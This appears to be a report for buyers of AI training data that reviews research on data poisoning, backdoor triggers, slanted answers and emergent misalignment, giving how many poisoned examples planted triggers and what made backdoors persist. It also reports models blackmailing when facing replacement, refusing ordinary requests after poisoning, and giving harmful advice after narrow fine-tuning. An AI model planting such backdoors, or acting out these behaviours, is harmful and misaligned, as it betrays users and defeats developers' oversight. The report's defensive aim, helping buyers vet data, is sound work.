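A reviewer who checked only whether each sample answer did the right thing would have approved all 10,000 of the first transcripts. The judge model applied roughly that standard, and the data had a modest effect. The buyer therefore needs to read the supplier's writing guidelines and check whether they require each answer to include reasons for its choice. The buyer should also ask who rewrites the drafts and which document guides the rewriting, and request samples from before and after it.

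The number of items in such a set is a poor guide to its value. Nearly tripling the better test-like set cut the rate from about 3% to 1%, while rewriting the advice answers cut it from 19% to 1%. If careful editing doubled a supplier's price per item, a buyer might well do better with half as many edited items. Editing would also give the editors and whoever wrote their guidelines considerable influence over the model, since their choices would affect every item.

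All this evidence comes from data that Anthropic produced in-house rather than bought, using Claude to generate the requests and answers and to do the rewriting. A staffing company's lawyers or ethicists might edit better or worse than Claude, and their prose would differ more from what the model already writes. Hou and colleagues' results on maths suggest that the prose difference could matter, but nobody has shown that it does for moral advice.

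The models were also old by the time the results came out. The researchers mostly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, partly because the blackmail scenario was published too late to appear in either model's pretraining data. They say they applied the methods to every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. But they also changed other parts of the training, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scale. Other developers might get different results with other base models.

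### Documents changed behaviour too

Kutasov and colleagues also report evidence against concentrating on fine-tuning examples. They trained base models on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, in forms common in pretraining text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned each model on a small set of general chats. With a large, well-built collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

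The advice set looks far more powerful per token, since the researchers' document collections grew to more than 300 million tokens. But the starting rates and tests differ, so a ratio of the two results would be meaningless. The documents also made up most of the data in their training stage, unlike a licensed archive mixed into pretraining.

Documents worked better than chats for teaching facts. The team turned each set of documents into conversations, each pairing a suitable question with a lightly reworded document as the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that the chat version can also teach the model that an assistant invents answers on the subject. A buyer who wants to add medical facts might therefore do better with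 well-written articles than with thousands of question-and-answer pairs, though the study didn't test medical data.

The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can even determine what it learns from the fine-tuning set. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. One collection explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

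A reviewer could read all of those cheese chats and still be unable to predict either result. An example's influence depends partly on what the model has already learned, which is a problem for any ranking that scores each purchase separately.

The same method worked on a more serious problem, self-preservation. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote guidance on it, trained two Qwen models on documents about that guidance, and fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In tests where the model acts as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for comparable results, although the documents added 41 million tokens of training. The advantage faded in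 one model when the fine-tuning set was large and included written reasoning.

The researchers also compared guidance that only listed rules with guidance that explained them. With rules alone, one model misused its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules cut this to 12%, and adding an equal length of explanation cut it to 2%. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' result and suggests a buyer should care about explanations in documents as well as in sample answers.

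### How widely the improvements spread

Anthropic's own researchers have since given a less encouraging account. In a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from someone close to the training, without an experiment comparable to those from May. It still deserves weight because it is more recent and because the test-like cases had failed in the same way.

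In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also reduced the problems on a test the agents had not used for tuning, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

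All ten problems had public tests that the agents could use to improve their methods. A buyer of safety data often lacks such a test for the situations it worries about most. If it buys good examples about medical emergencies, it can reasonably expect better answers on that subject, but it shouldn't assume the model will also behave better when filing expenses on its own.

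## Estimating how many examples can plant a hidden trigger

Researchers can measure a backdoor more precisely than an improvement in style or judgement, because they choose the planted behaviour, vary the number of poisoned examples, and count how often the trigger works. The results help a buyer estimate whether one dishonest contractor could submit enough items to change a model.

### Early experiments with about 100 examples

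In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's T5 models on about 500 short texts from each of ten collections. The model had to judge, for instance, whether a review was positive or a comment was toxic. The trigger was the name "James Bond", and the poisoned examples paired it with wrong labels. When 100 of the training examples, about 2%, were poisoned, the model labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive across 13 tasks that were not in the training data. Its accuracy on other texts did not change.

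Poisoned examples with correct labels also worked, though less well, and a reviewer who checked only the labels would have accepted all of them. A hundred of these examples gave a rate of 55.6%, and 400 gave 77.6%.

The team also used 756 poisoned examples to try to spoil the model's answers on any kind of task. When the team spread them over 36 training tasks, scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 43 to 46 points whenever the trigger appeared. The drop was only 10.6 points when all the examples were in two tasks, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a model without poisoned data. A contractor who works on only one type of task might therefore do less damage than the number of items suggests.

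Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, rewrote only the instructions in the training data, leaving the texts and labels unchanged. A few dozen rewritten instructions, about 1,000 tokens in total, were enough to plant a trigger. The most effective version succeeded 95% of the time on average across four classification datasets, compared with 46% for the best method that altered the texts. The planted behaviour also carried over to 15 other datasets. In a purchased set, one person may write the instruction for a whole batch of items, so a reviewer should read the instructions as carefully as the answers.

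The starting model also mattered. On three of the datasets, the attack succeeded 83% to 97% of the time on the base version of Llama 2 70B, but only 46% to 76% of the time on the chat version, which Meta had already trained with human preferences.

Most of these tests used classification, where a backdoor only has to change a short label. Neither team varied the amount of clean data, so the results can't show whether 100 examples would still be enough in a dataset a hundred times larger.

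### The same number in much larger datasets

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in both pretraining and fine-tuning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. For pretraining, they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest one trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double that number of tokens per parameter.

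The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and trained each combination three times, producing 72 models in total. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow requests.

The study detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Random tokens have a very high perplexity. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and an attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

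The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required the same share of the text for every model, poisoning the largest would have taken around 5,400 documents.

In another experiment, the team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour: switching from English to German after the trigger. Poisoned samples made up 0.1% to 5% of the data, depending on the run. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch, possibly because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

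For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer. The rest of the data was ordinary instructions and harmful requests that the assistant refused. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the team trained five models for most combinations. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the success rate, while a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect.

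The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. In a language-switching test, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The result for the largest dataset comes from only one or two runs per setting.

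Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. The team compared a Llama model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 with one fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Both became somewhat worse at answering multiple-choice science questions, but the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one. It refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger and complied with 96% of those that contained it.

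In the Llama experiment, the number of clean refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so a run with 50 poisoned examples had only 50 clean refusals, even in a dataset of 100,000. A real safety set can contain tens of thousands of refusals, as Olmo 3's does, and Souly and colleagues never tested a few dozen poisoned examples against close to that many.

The language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo does not have this limit. Every clean example was an English question without the trigger, answered in English, so each one taught the model not to switch languages when the trigger was absent. A hundredfold increase in these clean examples still didn't greatly raise the number of examples needed to plant the trigger. This is some reason to expect that thousands of extra refusals would not be enough protection either, although changing the language of an answer is very different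 from overcoming safety training.

The language-switching tests also allow a rough comparison between pretraining and fine-tuning. In one Pythia run that used only poisoned samples in each batch, the attack had a high success rate after four batches of 1,024, or about 4,100 samples, compared with 50 to 90 examples for GPT-3.5-turbo. That fits the claim that a fine-tuning example has more influence than a pretraining document. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training stage, because the models and learning rates also differed, and GPT-3.5-turbo was updated after each example while Pythia was updated only four times.

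### What the fitted formulas show

Souly and colleagues had software search for simple formulas that matched their results. For Llama, with *n* examples in total and *b* of them poisoned, the predicted success rate is

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

With *b* = 20, the inner term 0.86²⁰ is about 0.049. The prediction for 1,000 examples is therefore 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.049), or 61%. The table gives results for other combinations.

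| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Adding clean data substantially reduces the predicted success rate when there are only ten poisoned examples, but makes almost no difference when there are 50. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03%).

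A buyer should use these formulas only for the general shape of their curves. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 needed in the experiments. The Llama formula cannot exceed 86%, but the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the software is allowed to use, can produce a different formula.

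### What raises or lowers the number

The learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples were needed. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The number would have risen to 320 if only the product of the learning rate and the number of poisoned examples mattered, so the rough step in the earlier calculation gets the direction right but overstates the change.

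Repeated passes over the data also strengthen a backdoor. In Wan and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoor's success rate was 21.4% after two passes and 92.8% after ten. Stopping at two passes lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. Using a tenth of the learning rate for all ten passes cut the success rate to 29.9%, but reduced accuracy by 8 points. Most developers would probably not accept such losses to prevent an attack they have no evidence of.

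The order of the data matters too. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout training. A block at the beginning mostly lost its effect during the clean training that followed. A block at the end worked if it contained at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the learning rate fell towards zero. Twenty examples had some effect at the beginning and none at the end, which the researchers could not fully explain.

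More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to carry out an unauthorised action as well as the requested one when the trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their threshold of 90% success, and runs commonly reached it from about 1,000 poisoned examples. A run with 750 could fail even when the poisoned examples made up almost half of the data.

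In this experiment too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues', which varied it a hundredfold. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost identical training loss had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. A buyer who finds no backdoor in one trial model could therefore still get one by training on the same data again.

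Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful models carried out the unauthorised action on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%.

Clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it produce lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

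Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the behaviour unclear. The name and the number task always appear together, and training mostly links the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *m*))

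Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%, and adding 100,000 very similar clean examples raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) instead leaves the strength at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 similar clean ones raises it to just 6%.

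The experiments roughly matched this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean lists, the models gave no German answers, and even with 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones. A delivery can therefore look harmless in a separate trial and still plant a backdoor once the developer mixes it with similar examples. The experiments used small models and data built for the purpose, so it's unclear how often this would happen with purchased data.

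The results for different behaviours vary by more than a factor of ten.

| Planted behaviour | Training | Poisoned examples needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
| Positive labels for negative texts | Fine-tuning of T5 | About 100 | Wan and colleagues |
| Gibberish | Pretraining of four model sizes | 250, while 100 failed | Souly and colleagues |
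| German answers, learned from number lists | Fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B | About 500 | Clarke and colleagues |
| Unauthorised extra action | Fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B | 750 to 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |

The teams used different models, settings and definitions of success, so the table can't isolate the effect of complexity. It does show why a buyer shouldn't treat 50, 100 or 250 examples as a general safety limit. All five rows involve a definite trigger, and the numbers may be quite different for examples that teach bad habits without one.

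### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A model usually trains on other data after a purchased dataset, and some of that later training removes backdoors very effectively. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 ordinary clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%. The same kind of training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

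The examples with English answers directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could only choose such examples by luck. Ordinary safety training might counter a backdoor that causes harmful answers, but it probably wouldn't counter one that approves false refunds.

Other backdoors have survived further training. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned model on one of the other datasets, the success rate stayed between 74% and 100%. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, then gave it safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models. *Sleeper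 Agents* did not measure how few examples could plant a backdoor.

Newer experiments track backdoors through training similar to what developers use now. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three models that fix software bugs. It initially worked in all 100 test cases. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. These tasks did not contain the trigger, so the reinforcement learning presumably did not penalize the remaining backdoor behavior.

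A remaining rate of 7% is still serious for a system that receives the trigger repeatedly. If each exposure were independent, the chance of the planted behaviour appearing at least once in ten exposures would be about 50%. At a rate of 20%, the chance would be 89%.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports much greater persistence. Poisoned examples made up 25% or 50% of the original fine-tuning data, and the success rate stayed above 90% even after training on thousands of clean examples. Few buyers would receive such heavily poisoned data. The amount of poisoned data alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because Zhan and colleagues also planted their backdoor with many examples (2,345 pairs with and without the trigger), and clean fine-tuning removed most of it.

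*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active defence. The researchers trained a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, into an already poisoned model. Over 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others survived, became weaker, or started to produce the second backdoor's behaviour. The researchers then trained the model to stop responding to the known trigger, which reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and all the backdoors were installed by similar methods.

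Clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor planted during pretraining either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out commands. After clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the largest model produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. The rates for a single attempt were lower.

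Those rates required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. The 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, so a publisher supplying all of it would have had to fill the entire licensed archive from the earlier example with poisoned text. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment would be much easier to hide, but the team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survived post-training.

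### Why a small set is not automatically easier to backdoor

For backdoors, most of these experiments show that the number of bad examples matters much more than the surrounding data. The argument for checking small datasets first often assumes instead that bad examples are more dangerous when fewer good ones surround them. An attacker who needs 90 bad examples has to write 90 whether they make up 9% of a delivery of 1,000 items, 0.09% of a delivery of 100,000, or 0.001% of the nine million examples in the Rufus-Air mixture.

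A small set could even be harder to backdoor. If a contractor writes 1% of the items in each delivery, they write only ten items in a set of 1,000, but 1,000 items in a set of 100,000. If a backdoor takes 90 bad items, the contractor could plant it only in the larger set. Even if someone did get 90 bad items into the smaller set, they would be much easier to find there, because they would make up 9% of the set rather than 0.09%.

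Buyers should therefore estimate how many examples one person or supplier could place in a training stage across all deliveries. Three deliveries with 30 poisoned examples each may have the same effect as one with 90, because the developer mixes them before training. A reviewer who checked each delivery separately would see only 30 of the 90 at a time.

The developer's own processing can increase the number of times a trigger appears in training. With the repetition in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, a trigger planted in the wording of ten maths problems could appear 320 times. Repeating ten problems may teach a backdoor less efficiently than using 320 different ones, but Wan and colleagues' results for two and ten passes over the training data show that repetition can have a large effect.

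Fine-tuning data may still deserve more attention than licensed text, for reasons other than its size. It is used later in training, so fewer stages remain that could weaken a backdoor. A supplier's contractors also write requests and answers in the form the model will use, whereas a publisher mostly supplies articles. For the same reasons, a large set of agent recordings used near the end of training could be riskier than a tiny expert set used in mid-training, particularly if many outside workers could edit the recordings.

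## Estimating the damage from wrong or slanted examples without a trigger

A trigger lets a model learn from good and bad examples with little conflict, because training can link the bad behaviour to the trigger. Careless medical answers in a purchased dataset have no trigger. If the model also trains on good answers to similar questions, training on each kind of answer makes the other less likely. The proportion of bad examples can therefore matter as well as their number.

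A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model can't tell the requests on a subject apart, a share *s* of the sample answers are bad, and the model gives a bad answer with probability *p*. Its average loss is then

−*s* log *p* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)

Training loss is lowest when the model's rate of bad answers, *p*, equals their share of the training examples, *s*. A hundred bad answers among 1,000 examples would lead to bad answers 10% of the time, while the same hundred among 10,000 would lead to 1%. When a trigger marks the bad examples, *s* is 100% for inputs that contain the trigger, however much clean data is in the dataset. This fits most experiments, in which planting a trigger took a nearly constant number of examples.

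Real models don't follow this formula exactly. They already strongly favor good answers when fine-tuning starts, training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum, and habits learned on one subject carry over to others. But the formula suggests comparing bad examples with others on the same subject, as in the earlier calculation of weight, rather than with the whole dataset.

### Slant on one topic or task

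In an early experiment, described in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to mention McDonald's in their answers. They took 52,000 requests with answers from GPT-4 and had another language model rewrite 1% to 10% of the answers so that they mentioned McDonald's but still answered the request. They then fine-tuned Meta's OPT models, which had 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model trained on the altered data listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. The brand appeared more often as the share of altered answers rose, and larger models learned to mention it more readily.

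In a second test, the replacement answers were polite refusals of ordinary requests. The poisoned models learned to give new excuses, such as claiming to have no access to real-time information when asked which US state is the largest. The refusals in the training data had a lower perplexity than the original answers (3.68 against 3.90), so a filter for unnatural text would have let them through.

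Both behaviours applied to requests of any kind, so the altered examples competed with all the clean ones. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, limited the slant to a single topic. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, after replacing 520 of them (1%) with requests about one topic, each paired with a subtly negative answer. The share of negative answers on that topic rose from 0% to 44.5% for Joe Biden, from 6% to 72% for OpenAI, and from 10% to 32% for abortion.

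The model answered general requests about as well as before. When the team applied the same instruction to 520 randomly chosen requests, as in Shu and colleagues' method, the rates were only 10.5%, 34.5% and 22%. Most of those answers presumably never mentioned the topic.

Much smaller numbers also worked. Twenty-six examples (0.05% of the data) raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. One contractor could easily write that many. Using more than 520 made no further difference, probably because some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for slant.

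Yan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was the easiest target because the pretraining text contained less about it than about abortion. If so, it would be easier to slant a model's answers about a new product or a small company than about an old controversy. They also tried to make the model add an irrelevant line to its Python programs, which was harder. The attack began to work at about 260 examples, and with 520 the line appeared in 39.6% of answers.

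The researchers found the slant in the model's answers hard to recognise without checking outside sources. They had more success filtering the training data by having ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and discarding those with low scores. This removed most of the altered examples in most tests, apparently because an unrequested slant makes an answer look slightly worse. The filter was less effective against slant on abortion and against praise for Biden.

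In a more recent test with newer models, ten examples were enough to plant specific content in a model's answers. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) added ten altered examples to 1,000 sound ones from 20 other tasks and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. In the main test, the altered examples were poems written from a title. Each contained either a fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any word from a category, such as years. On average, the fine-tuned models included the planted content in 38.8% of new poems. With the most effective set of ten examples for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The content appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

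The design of the ten examples mattered more than the size of the model. Using the fixed word five times in each poem, rather than once, raised the average rate from 26% to 57.7%. The models could also learn a category, such as years. After training on poems with seven different years, they used 39 on average, and most of the years in their poems were not in the altered examples. A search for one repeated word could therefore miss the pattern. The effect was weaker in longer texts. With a single mention, the rate was 33.7% for 100-word poems and 11.4% for 1,000-word poems. Two story-writing tasks also had lower averages, 22% and 12.3%.

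These rates may not hold for other fine-tuning sets. The 1,000 sound examples included no poems written from a title, so the altered examples made up 1% of the dataset but all of its examples of that task. Thousands of ordinary poems might have diluted the effect. Most runs also used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added parameters. When Sun and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the average rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think LoRA gives the altered examples more relative influence, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain much of the gap.

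Bad examples tied to a dialect can affect a model much like those tied to a topic. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired requests in African American Vernacular English with demeaning answers and mixed them into ordinary instruction data for two small Llama models. With 200 such examples among about 4,000, toxicity scores for requests in that dialect were 23.8 in the smaller model and 35.1 in the larger one. With 200 among 15,000, the scores were 66.1 in the smaller model and 2.4 in the larger one. These results are too noisy to show whether the number or the share of bad examples matters more, but they are a reason to test a fine-tuned model with more than standard English.

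### Broad harm from narrow errors

Some bad examples change a model's behaviour far outside their own subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these answers included violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for the eradication of humanity.

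Secure code did not have this effect, and according to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did insecure code presented as educational. So flaws in the code were not enough to cause it. It seems to matter whether the example shows an assistant harming the user without telling them. A reviewer should therefore read each answer together with its request, which may show whether insecure code was given as a lesson or slipped in without the user's knowledge.

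Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests and three versions of the answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. All the wrong sets made the model broadly misaligned, and the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank.

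The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They found the features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them. In ordinary text, one of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

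Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can also change its behavior on other topics. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and making a malicious character more likely reduces the loss on every bad example at once. The model then also shows that character's other habits, which have nothing to do with cars.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. With code, it took 75% (4,500 examples). The internal feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, when the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

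Because the total never changed, the number of bad examples and their share rose together. The experiment therefore can't show whether 1,500 wrong health answers would have the same effect in a mixture of 60,000 examples, or whether that effect would take 15,000. A buyer with a large mixture would need to know this before applying either threshold.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the graders counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Still, subtle errors did at least as much harm, which matters because a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept them.

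The broad misbehaviour was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code 35 more updates, each with four sound examples. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The health advice was less effective than secure code at stopping the model from writing insecure code.

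Sound data later in training would therefore probably suppress the broad misbehaviour but might leave errors on the original subject in place. Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritise checking data used near the end of training.

### Ordinary human mistakes and newer models

Language models instructed to be wrong wrote nearly all the bad data in these experiments, but a buyer is more likely to receive honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested three sets of faulty human data, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software and 5,039 poor answers to maths questions. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1%. The feature linked to malicious characters was also barely active.

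Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using chemistry questions from an online forum. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more. Since even the highest-voted answers had this effect, mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

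Part of the cause may be that human prose differs from what the model would write. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o lightly reword four of their human datasets, models trained on the reworded versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. To measure the harm caused by mistakes alone, a buyer would need to compare the trained model with one trained on sound human answers, not just with the original model.

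The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using questions outside each dataset's subject. For each kind, they calculated

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) ÷ (1 − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and *r*₂ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

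The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fading. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and they suspect that Qwen scored low because they used LoRA, which left a large part of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

Training on insecure code, the first known cause of emergent misalignment, produced an average score of zero across these models on the eight questions that many studies use, but a score of 0.18 for discrimination. Training on one set of wrong maths answers also produced a score of zero on the eight questions, but 0.31 for deception. A buyer who used only those eight questions would have missed both changes.

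### How much wrong data a subject can absorb

Someone who buys medical answers will want to know whether they make the model's medical advice worse before asking about broad misalignment. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. They varied the share of correct answers from 10% to 90% in five steps and tested each model on about 100 new questions from the same subject. The wrong answers in these training sets contained obvious errors.

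| Wrong answers in training | Code: poor or dangerous | Finance: dangerous | Health: dangerous | Law: dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (600) | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% (1,500) | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% (3,000) | 10% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 75% (4,500) | 29% | 51 | 51 | 37 |
| 90% (5,400) | 49% | 72 | 71 | 87 |

For the first two rows, the paper's abstract says that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically worsens performance on the subject, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The figures in the table support the results section. For code, the original model gave 4% poor or dangerous answers, and 10% or 25% bad data made almost no difference. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data supplier that benefits if buyers believe even a few errors do serious damage.

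Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones on the subject of the training data. When 75% of the finance answers were subtly wrong, 3 of 50 test answers were dangerous, compared with 51 of 98 for obvious errors. When 90% were wrong, however, subtle errors did more damage on unrelated questions, where 38.9% of answers were malicious, compared with 22.5% for obvious errors. No finance model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when half or more of its data was correct, and the code models never did.

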